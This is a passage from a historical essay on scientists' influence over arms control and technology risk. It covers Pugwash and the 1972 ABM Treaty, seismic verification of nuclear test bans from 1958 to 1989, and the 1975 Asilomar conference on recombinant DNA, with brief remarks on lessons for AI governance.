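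President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried again in June at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" when McNamara explained the argument over lunch. Read's official summary, in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, shows that Kosygin was willing to agree if the talks covered the whole arms race, including offensive weapons. McNamara and Johnson replied that they had meant this all along. Johnson kept asking when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the second day, Kosygin answered that he saw no real prospects while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East was unsettled.

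These records don't fit well with the simplest version of the story, in which Millionshchikov changed his mind and the Soviet leaders then followed him. In 1967 the premier knew the argument and found it repellent. He was hearing it directly from British and American officials, so he didn't need to learn it from scientists. But his main practical objection was to limiting defences alone, and the 1972 agreements largely met it by limiting offensive missiles as well. Some of what he said in 1967 may have been bargaining.

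A conversation after the summit better shows what scientists could add. According to an American record held by the National Security Archive, a Soviet diplomat mentioned extended debate within the Soviet government. He complained that a diplomat could hardly argue about the subject because opponents of an agreement (evidently the military) could raise technical points that he couldn't dispute. A physicist from the Academy of Sciences could answer them. The diplomat also thought that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin privately, since the large audience had inhibited him. The Pugwash rules rest on roughly the same reasoning.

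The debate was visible at Pugwash too. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting defences and a Soviet military official spoke against it. Their disagreement caught the attention of the political leaders. That December, Soviet government officials attended a Doty group meeting. Millionshchikov finally opposed missile defences in public at the 1969 conference in Sochi, a month before the two governments opened arms talks in Helsinki.

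The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, one around the capital and one around a missile field, and in 1974 they cut this to one each. Rani doubts that the treaty did much directly to slow the arms race. Neither government was about to build a defence against a full-scale attack, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads went on growing quickly. The treaty probably did more good by improving relations and making later negotiations easier.

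### What the archives show

The main study of Pugwash's part is Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers from both sides. Evangelista concluded that transnational groups at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy by bringing information and ideas into a closed society.

Evangelista particularly valued a draft report that Millionshchikov wrote for the leadership of the Academy of Sciences in September 1972. In a passage quoted in Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), Millionshchikov claimed that governments had later discussed several Pugwash proposals and used them in working out treaties. He named six agreements, including the missile treaty. However, as Evangelista acknowledges, Millionshchikov was writing to justify continued state support for his own group. The report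 is still some evidence of Pugwash's influence, because its readers were senior enough to have recognised a wild exaggeration.

Nobody has found good evidence that a scientist changed a Soviet leader's mind. Before the book came out, Evangelista was already saying that the archives held less than one might hope, according to notes of a conversation in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994). The remaining evidence is circumstantial. The scientists had personal and institutional ties to Leonid Brezhnev, Kosygin and the commission that dealt with arms control, and Soviet officials later defended limits on missile defence in the Americans' terms. The officials may have believed what they were saying or chosen language that would please the Americans.

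The last step, from the scientists' advice to the leaders' decision, is therefore an inference, which is why Rani's odds are even. Evangelista himself lists other causes of Soviet–American cooperation on security, including rough equality in nuclear forces, the cost of the arms race and memories of the Second World War.

Later historians have studied the national groups in more detail without settling the question of influence. Kubbig, writing before Evangelista's book appeared, was the most confident, crediting the Americans with a "radical change" in Moscow's position. Kraft and Sachse think influence is difficult to demonstrate here and propose other signs of importance, such as how long Pugwash has lasted. Longevity seems a poor substitute, since governments may tolerate a conference for decades because it is harmless or a convenient place to collect intelligence.

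### Credit for the other treaties

British Pugwash writes that the conferences "have been widely credited with laying the foundations" for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the missile treaty, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, but the specific contributions it describes are more modest.

For the 1963 test ban, it cites a proposal from a 1962 Pugwash meeting for sealed, unmanned seismic stations. These would have helped to police a ban on underground tests, but the treaty did not ban those tests.

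A working group at the 1967 conference reviewed drafts of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty that the American and Soviet governments had submitted, and suggested ways to make them more acceptable. This was perhaps useful, but the governments had already chosen the treaty's main terms.

The claims about chemical and biological weapons are stronger. From 1959, Pugwash workshops on these weapons brought official negotiators together with technical, industrial and academic experts. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993, after more than thirty years of workshops, and British Pugwash credits much of it to Julian Perry Robinson, who had served on its executive committee. The group also attributes the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 to close cooperation between Pugwash, the World Health Organization and Solly Zuckerman, who chaired a UN-appointed committee. That explanation leaves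 out the governments that had to give up the weapons. Kraft and Sachse also mention Pugwash's influence in this field, but their sources are Perry Robinson and Martin Kaplan, a former secretary general of Pugwash.

The Nobel committee gave the 1995 peace prize jointly to Rotblat and Pugwash for their "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms", but its citation doesn't credit them with any treaty.

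### The charge of propaganda

American critics were suspicious of Pugwash from early on. In 1961 the staff of the US Senate's internal security subcommittee published a critical analysis of the conferences, and the harshest critics called Pugwash a communist front. Soviet hard-liners, meanwhile, complained that it served Western imperialism. In 1980 the US House intelligence committee received a report that Soviet delegates were using Pugwash to spread propaganda. Rotblat responded in a 1998 lecture that a few of the Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line, but that most were genuine scientists and behaved like it.

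The critics were right about the Soviet government's aims. In the early years it hoped to use the conferences to promote its foreign policy, chose delegates it considered reliable and tried, with mixed success, to dictate what they said. At least one participant was a KGB agent. But Rotblat seems to have been right about most of the delegates. The historian Fabian Lüscher, whose work Rani draws on, describes them as balancing the risk of losing their places if they contradicted their government too loudly against the risk that Western colleagues would stop taking them seriously if they only repeated its positions. In 1967 the Soviet delegates also argued with each other about missile defence in front of foreigners, which a delegation that existed purely for propaganda would not have done.

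Government control also had an advantage, because a state that debriefs its delegates hears what the other side told them. The KGB agent may have reported directly to the top leadership.

### Access to leaders

Soviet scientists had less freedom to criticise their government than Western scientists did, but they could reach its leaders more easily. Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". Members of the Academy of Sciences belonged to the Soviet elite, and a few people at the top made the decisions. In Washington, scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. Rotblat and the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, two of the main organisers, were outsiders whom their own governments distrusted.

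Pugwash made up for this by inviting Western participants with better connections, and from about 1960 Washington and London began to send their own advisers. The economist Walt Rostow, for example, attended Pugwash and, around 1960, took part in a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control with Doty, Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy. By 1967 he was an assistant to President Johnson. The State Department sent him the notes of Kosygin's outburst in London, and he and Bundy were at lunch in Glassboro when Johnson pressed Kosygin for a date.

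The missile treaty could work as it did only because scientists on both sides had access to their leaders. If the Soviet scientists alone had been well connected, they might have persuaded Moscow to want limits that Washington wasn't offering. Soviet leaders, in turn, would have heard the case for limits mainly from their adversary if only the American scientists had such access. Even so, these connections helped only because the timing was right and the scientists were recommending something the leaders already had reasons to do.

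Pugwash's access to Western governments extended as far as a back channel on Vietnam. After a Pugwash meeting in 1967 that Kissinger attended, French participants carried messages to Ho Chi Minh, with the support of Johnson and McNamara. British Pugwash quotes McNamara, who later joined Pugwash, as saying that this laid the foundation for the Paris negotiations.

Some people now want a Pugwash for AI, but it is hard to know how much of this would carry over. Evangelista points out that Americans and Chinese already have extensive contacts, so a meeting of scientists is less special than it was in 1957. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that Soviet scientists had.

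### After the Cold War

Pugwash did not register as an international non-governmental organisation until 1991. It had refused for decades because it thought formal status would make it slower and less independent. Since then it has worked more on regional conflicts, holding unofficial talks on Iran's nuclear programme and Middle East security, and bringing Indians and Pakistanis together to discuss Kashmir and nuclear weapons. It sent a delegation to Pyongyang in 2004. Its British group has also taken up climate change and new technologies, and its student branch held a conference on AI and security in London in January 2024.

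Pugwash now describes itself as a community of scientists, scholars, experts and current and former policymakers who still meet in their personal capacities, without formal membership. It claims less for its recent work than for its work during the Cold War. British Pugwash credits the India–Pakistan meetings with promoting progress but names no agreement resulting from them. *Pugwash in the 21st Century* describes a "modest impact on world politics" and a considerable reputation.

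In 1996 Kubbig urged Pugwash to make missile defence a priority again because American policy was gravely endangering the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

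## Scientists and the verification of a nuclear test ban

The scientists at Pugwash chose their own subjects, but in 1958 governments asked a different group of scientists whether the nuclear powers could tell if one of them cheated on an agreement to stop testing. The group reached a joint answer in seven weeks, and within five months the two sides were disputing it. In 1986 American seismologists, backed by a campaign group, took up the same question and set up instruments near the main Soviet test site.

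### The 1958 Conference of Experts

When President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts in April 1958, Khrushchev at first refused, saying that a test ban was a political matter. He gave way in May, but the two sides never agreed on what the meeting was for. Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviets took this to mean a treaty would follow, while the Americans wanted to find out whether one was feasible.

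Barth points out in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the choice of American delegates was political, even though Washington tried to keep politics out and the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that the American scientists would need no political guidance. The delegates were one opponent of a ban, one moderate supporter and a "neutral" chairman, the physicist James Fisk. The Soviet delegation, under the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat.

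Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva on 1 July. They soon agreed that sound, radio waves and radioactive debris would give away tests in the air, and that sound would give away tests in the sea. Underground tests were harder, because a deep enough explosion gives off only seismic waves, much as an earthquake does. The experts also had records of just one contained underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

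The scientists knew one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground up at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. A clear downward first movement at any station therefore rules out an explosion. But anyone could reverse a seismograph's record by switching a few wires, so the Western experts wouldn't rely on stations run by the suspected country.

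The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to detect. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who headed the British delegation, suggested a compromise of ten ships and 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers. He believed this network would identify 90% of the earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the experts estimated at 20 to 100 a year.

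In August, both sides accepted a system based on Penney's plan, but the West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each country. The experts left this unresolved, and the governments spent much of the next five years arguing about it.

### New data and the "big hole"

In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in the Hardtack II series. The following January, American negotiators told the Soviets that these tests had produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed. Each explosion could therefore be confused with many more earthquakes, since small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Geneva network would be reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes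 a year might look like five-kiloton explosions.

At the suggestion of Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, Albert Latter and other scientists at the RAND Corporation then worked out in theory how a country could cheat by setting off a bomb inside a very large underground cavity. A tightly buried bomb crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong pulse. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to flex and spring back, so much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton bomb might pass for a one-kiloton bomb.

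A panel set up by Eisenhower's science adviser thought a factor of ten was more likely. Tests with chemical explosives in 1960 generally supported the theory, though with a factor below 300. But digging such a hole in secret would be hard. In 1962 the United States planned a $3.2 million cavity for a test of only a tenth of a kiloton. By 1965 it had spent more than that and hadn't begun to build the cavity.

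### How a technical dispute becomes political

In November 1959 Soviet, American and British scientists met again in Geneva to examine the new data. Barth's account of this meeting, drawn from the verbatim records, shows them disagreeing about almost everything, including whether the American seismographs were good enough. The most consequential dispute was over two formulas relating the seismic magnitude *M* of an explosion to its yield *Y* in kilotons:

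- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 by the first formula and 4.2 by the second. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than such an explosion, and the Soviets eventually estimated 3,000.

The Soviet scientists had left out the smaller explosions, along with readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves. There was a reasonable seismological case for excluding those stations. But the American statistician John Tukey said that anyone who handled data this way "would be looked at in a very peculiar way" by other statisticians. A later formula for the Nevada test site, which Richards and Zavales quote, gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the two. (The comparison is rough, since the delegations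 also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use.)

Every scientist's position matched his nationality, but Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. On the American side, Hans Bethe was a prominent supporter of a test ban, yet he joined Latter, who opposed one, in presenting and defending the big-hole theory, which hurt the case for a ban.

The scientists disagreed partly because the data were so thin that defensible choices could produce opposite answers. Fedorov also treated the 1958 report as binding, because a treaty was supposed to rest on it, while Fisk treated it as a finding that new evidence could overturn. And both governments had asked the scientists whether monitoring would be *adequate*, which seismology can't settle. A seismologist can estimate how many explosions would go unnoticed, but how many a country can tolerate depends on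 what it thinks another country would gain by cheating. The meeting ended with each delegation attaching its own views to the report.

The optimists turned out to be right. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. The direction of the first movement proved unreliable, because background noise often hides it. Seismologists succeeded partly because of another test, which they developed from about 1963, too late for the Geneva negotiations. It compares surface waves with waves through the Earth's interior. When the interior waves are equally strong, earthquakes produce surface waves that are on average more than six times as large as those from explosions.

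### Sealed stations and the number of inspections

Three American and three Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962 proposed a large network of sealed, automatic seismic stations. An international authority would collect the records, and would have so much more data that it would need to request "very few on-site inspections", according to the statement quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1962). The Soviet government adopted the idea within weeks and offered three sites for these "black boxes".

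In his letter of 28 December 1962, published as Kennedy (1963), *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, President Kennedy objected that the American signatories of the proposal hadn't represented the government and that none of them were seismologists. Khrushchev had called it a British proposal that the Americans accepted, while Kennedy had heard that it was Soviet. Kennedy also argued that the three sites lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so the stations would detect more events without showing that many of them were natural. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations, but in January the Americans still wanted at least seven, and he would accept only three.

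The two governments were also haggling over inspections. The United States had started by asking for about twenty a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets had offered three in 1960, withdrawn the offer in 1961, and now offered two or three again. They believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had privately accepted a similar number. Dean (1963) denied this in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. He said the Americans had wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events, which meant twelve if the Soviet estimate of 60 events was correct and twenty if there were 100. Better instruments had since allowed him to suggest eight to ten. He argued that two or three would be useless, because an inspecting country would always keep one in reserve and agonise over using the others.

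By March 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1963) reports that government witnesses told Congress that about 75 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified without the sealed stations or other extra data. Dean's formula would have given fifteen inspections. Officials justified the lower number by citing geography and intelligence, but there was no seismological basis for treating seven as safe and three as dangerous. Some opponents would have rejected either number. Senator Thomas Dodd argued that methods of hiding tests had improved faster than methods of detecting them, and that no treaty was acceptable if it left any possibility of cheating.

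That summer the governments gave up on a full ban. The treaty they signed left underground testing legal and provided for no inspections. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. The Geneva network was never built, but Richards and Zavales conclude that it would have worked about ten times better than its designers had thought necessary.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

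In the 1980s the Reagan administration refused to stop testing, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the purpose was to show that verification "is not an obstacle" to a ban. Unlike the experts of 1958, NRDC had decided on its conclusion in advance, but it also had to make the equipment work.

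The project was private on the American side, but the Soviet leadership formally backed it. The decision *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) accepted a memo from the foreign minister, the defence minister, the head of the nuclear weapons industry and others, and instructed diplomats to inform Washington that the Soviet government supported the scientists' agreement. It is dated 9 July, six weeks after the agreement was signed. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that the Americans set up their first station near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on the same day.

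The stations never monitored a Soviet nuclear test at close range. When they opened, there were no tests to record because Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet testing in August 1985. When testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviets had the instruments switched off during explosions. The Americans could still record earthquakes, background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves. In September 1987 the two teams also set off three large chemical explosions in the region to test the stations' sensitivity.

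This information mattered because rock affects how large an explosion looks from far away. The two governments' 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons from the end of March 1976, and American officials suspected the Soviets of breaking this limit. Under the formulas that Richards and Zavales give for the two test sites, a 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.1. Applying the Nevada formula to that magnitude would give a yield of about 470 kilotons. American analysts made some allowance for geology, so their error was smaller, but it could still make a legal test look like a violation.

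The US government didn't openly oppose the project, but doubted that it would lead to a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*. A Russian history, Amramina and Pilipenko's *Советско-американский проект*, credits the project and the conclusion that the Soviets hadn't broken the limit with restarting stalled negotiations, and with showing that scientists can sometimes achieve what politicians can't. In the summer of 1986 the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification, and in 1988 they measured explosions at each other's test sites. The stations had made it very hard to object that Moscow would never let foreigners put instruments near its test site. But Washington had other reasons for testing, and continued to test until 1992.

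### The warhead on the *Slava*

The physicist Thomas Cochran of NRDC and Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, led the seismic project and then a second one, as Hughes notes in *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*. The United States was resisting limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, arguing that nobody could verify compliance. On 5 July 1989, off Yalta in the Black Sea, the Soviet government let American physicists place a germanium detector on a missile launcher aboard the cruiser *Slava*, about 70 centimetres from the centre of a nuclear warhead. Neither superpower had knowingly let outsiders bring such an instrument so close to one of its warheads before.

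After twenty minutes the detector had recorded gamma rays characteristic of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. It could probably have identified them from four metres away. Soviet scientists also tested a neutron detector carried by helicopter.

US officials had raised two objections to such inspections. The Energy Department feared that they would reveal how American warheads were designed. The experiment answered this fairly well, since the physicists found nothing of military significance about the design in their data, not even the warhead's yield. Navy representatives objected that a crew could shield a warhead, hide it below deck or leave it ashore. The experiment didn't test any of these possibilities, because the *Slava*'s warhead was unshielded and sat in an exposed launcher above the deck. The problem of hidden warheads is still unsolved. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a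 nuclear weapon for space* (2026) revisited the experiment while asking how anyone could prove that a satellite carries a warhead.

### Gorbachev's part

Sceptics can reply that Gorbachev's choices mattered more than anything the scientists did. He had stopped Soviet testing nine months before NRDC signed its agreement. The Academy answered to his government, and the *Slava* belonged to his navy. One of the seismologists who went to Kazakhstan told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, of "a strong suspicion" that the Soviets had reasons other than science. Seismology had improved greatly since Khrushchev offered his three sealed stations, but it was already good enough to verify a ban by the late 1960s, when no Soviet leader let American scientists in.

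This explains well why the stations were possible, but the scientists were still needed. Gorbachev wanted the Americans to join his moratorium and Reagan wouldn't, so he needed American partners who could accept his offer without their government's agreement. If he had only announced that he would allow monitoring, officials in Washington could have dismissed it as propaganda, which was harder to do once American seismologists were in Kazakhstan collecting data.

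Neither he nor the scientists could persuade Washington to accept a ban. Governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive treaty until 1996. It provided for a network of 170 seismic stations, about as many as Penney had proposed in 1958. Three years later the US Senate rejected the treaty, and verification was again one of the objections.

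## The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

The molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 were doing the worrying experiments themselves, so they had more power over their subject than the seismologists, who could show that a test ban was verifiable but could not stop governments from testing. The biologists gave up some of these experiments for seven months, then wrote safety rules that the US government adopted in a stricter form. People who want scientists to restrain a new technology have cited Asilomar ever since, and AI researchers held their own meeting there in 2017. But the dangers the biologists feared turned out to barely exist, so it is hard to tell how well their rules would have worked against real dangers.

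### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts a piece of DNA from one organism and joins it to a *vector*, a small piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a living cell. The biologist then puts the combined molecule into a host cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA as it multiplies.

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his colleagues joined the DNA of the monkey virus SV40 to DNA that included genes from the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. SV40 causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, describes putting the new molecule into *E. coli* as the natural next step, though the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says Berg hadn't planned to do so. After talking to Berg's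 graduate student Janet Mertz, the biologist Robert Pollack objected that bacteria carrying tumour genes might infect people in the laboratory. Berg was annoyed and didn't quite believe it, but after asking colleagues and friends he couldn't be certain his staff were safe, so he put the experiment on hold.

Some evidence about SV40 was reassuring. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccines, and Singer (1977) notes in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that millions of people received the virus in the 1950s without any sign of related illness. However, those people had not carried the virus's genes in their gut bacteria.

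Berg was also uneasy because many of the newcomers to this work were biochemists who treated viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned how microbiologists protect themselves. In January 1973 he organised a first, much less famous conference at Asilomar on laboratory hazards.

### The 1974 moratorium

That June, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described a far easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms. The audience was excited and then worried. A majority voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and the two chairs of the conference wrote to the academy's president. In the letter, which they also made public, Singer and Soll (1973) warned of "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a committee to study the problem.

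The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its own letter in *Science* in July 1974. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they didn't already have it. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

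Many scientists disliked the request, and nobody could enforce it, but everyone seems to have complied. It helped that the committee had asked for little. According to Grace, it kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it. The pause was also likely to be brief, since a meeting to reconsider it was only months away. The eleven signatories included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. The National Library of Medicine calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The American physicists who held back their papers on fission in 1940 had continued their experiments.

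### Four days in February

The conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at a former YWCA camp on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited scientists who were using the technique or considering it, people chosen by the session chairs, and experts on the hazards. They didn't ask governments to send official representatives, although the National Academy of Sciences sponsored the meeting and two US agencies paid for it.

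Small working groups did much of the work in advance. One dealt with bacteria and their plasmids (small rings of DNA that make convenient vectors), another with animal viruses, and a third with DNA from animals and other complex organisms. Each group met once or twice, chose speakers and drafted proposals. At Asilomar, participants used their free time to design bacteria too feeble to live outside a laboratory.

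Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that year, remembered the event as "both exciting and confusing" (Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Watson had changed his mind since signing the moratorium letter and now heckled, saying nobody could even measure the risks. One researcher announced he had swallowed his own engineered bacteria and felt fine. Participants tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's might not be. Pollack later admitted he would probably have explained his worries away if his own work had been at stake.

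The lawyers spoke on the last evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg asking for a place on the programme, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if recombinant DNA hurt somebody. This frightened the audience, and Grace reports that it encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day.

The organisers had drafted a statement. They didn't expect a consensus, so they planned to present it as their own without a vote, but the participants insisted on one. They debated and amended the draft section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume with proper precautions. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the document.

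The published text differs somewhat from the one participants approved, because the organisers redrafted it after the conference to take account of comments that arrived by post. Some participants were unhappy with the differences. The organisers also refused to publish one working group's dissenting view at length. The historian Sheldon Krimsky suspects they feared that a public disagreement would invite outsiders to take control. Henry Bourne, relying on Cohen and Boyer, goes further and claims that people were too intimidated to vote as they believed. This claim is hard to check, but Cohen himself voted no.

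### Matching containment to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) states the rule behind the agreement, which was that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Participants who disagreed about how dangerous the research was could still agree on which experiments were more dangerous.

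The scheme used two kinds of barrier, each protecting against a failure of the other. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment uses hosts and vectors that can't survive or spread outside it.

| Level of risk | Experiments | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
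| Low | New organisms, unlikely to be much more harmful than the originals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing hosts and vectors until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | A significant chance of disease or ecological harm | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Hosts and vectors that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
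| High | Possible harm is severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

A few experiments were too dangerous for any level of containment. Scientists were not to copy DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copy genes for toxins, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

If a biologist wanted to cut up all of a monkey's DNA and copy the fragments in *E. coli*, the Asilomar statement called for a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host. The fragments might include a dormant virus, and a monkey virus is more likely than a frog virus to infect people. Once the biologist had identified a fragment and knew what it did, work on it could continue with ordinary vectors in the same laboratory, or move to a low-risk laboratory when safer vectors became available.

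Much of this depended on weakened bacteria that did not yet exist. The participants expected to have them soon and thought these bacteria would make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Nearly two years later, NIH had certified a single weakened strain, for use with either of two plasmids, and one modified virus that infects bacteria. The weakened bacteria later proved hardier than their designers had believed.

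### Guidelines backed by grants

NIH spent sixteen months turning the statement into detailed guidelines, which Fredrickson issued on 23 June 1976. One advisory committee debated three versions. Another considered whether the guidelines protected the public, with the help of added consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. According to NIH (1976), the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions than the guidelines did.

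The guidelines numbered the physical containment levels P1 to P4 and the biological levels EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*. At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and at EK3 researchers also had to confirm this in animals. The monkey experiment now required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so a biologist who wanted to do the experiment had to find one of the few P4 laboratories. DNA from monkey embryos, which is less likely to contain viruses, needed only P3 and EK2. After isolating a fragment and showing that it was free of harmful genes, the biologist could move down to P2 and EK1.

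These rules weren't law, but an agency could withhold money from anyone who disobeyed them. Researchers had to describe the hazards and their precautions in grant applications, and their institutions had to set up committees to certify the facilities. The Congressional Research Service (1982) records that other federal agencies adopted the same rules, but the rules didn't cover privately funded research. Companies apparently followed them anyway. They had more money than universities to spend on safety, and good reasons to avoid an accident.

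Asilomar differed from Pugwash most in its tie to funding. The biologists didn't need to persuade a head of government, because their main funder had paid for part of the conference and could make following the conference's conclusions a condition of nearly everyone's funding. The moratorium had worked without that pressure, but it lasted only seven months and covered only a few experiments.

### The dispute in Cambridge

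On the day NIH issued its guidelines, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, crowded into City Hall for a hearing on a laboratory Harvard wanted to build. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* quotes the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warning of a creation that "turns around to destroy the creator". Two weeks later, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 containment levels. The council later extended it by three months.

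The council also set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. The board heard 75 hours of testimony, deliberated for another 25, and concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) passed by nine votes to none. It made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the work, with fines of $200 a day. It required laboratories to try to monitor whether engineered bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines. It also banned any experiment that needed more than P3 and EK2, which ruled out the monkey experiment unless the DNA came from embryos. (The National Library of Medicine writes that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law, which overlooks this one.)

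Scientists had feared that public involvement would lead to crippling restrictions, but a group of citizens with enough time to study the question came to nearly the same view as the experts. This was good news for the researchers, but it also weakens the case for excluding such citizens from Asilomar.

### Relaxing the rules

The Asilomar statement had asked for strict standards at first and looser ones as knowledge improved, and NIH promised to review its guidelines at least once a year. Within a few years, experience suggested that the danger was minimal. Biologists also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unnatural than they had seemed in 1975. Berg and Singer (1995) reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them. By 2004, Berg estimated that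 hundreds of millions of experiments had been done, with no documented harm to public health.

Berg and Singer are proud of this flexibility, with some justification. Regulators often act only after an accident and then keep the rules even when the risk has gone. An agency can relax guidelines much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

### Grace's study

The researcher Katja Grace did a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, on whether the success story is true. She wanted to know whether efforts to prepare for AI resembled anything that had worked before, and interviewed Berg, his fellow organiser David Baltimore and the geneticist George Church. MIRI noted that nobody had independently vetted the conclusions.

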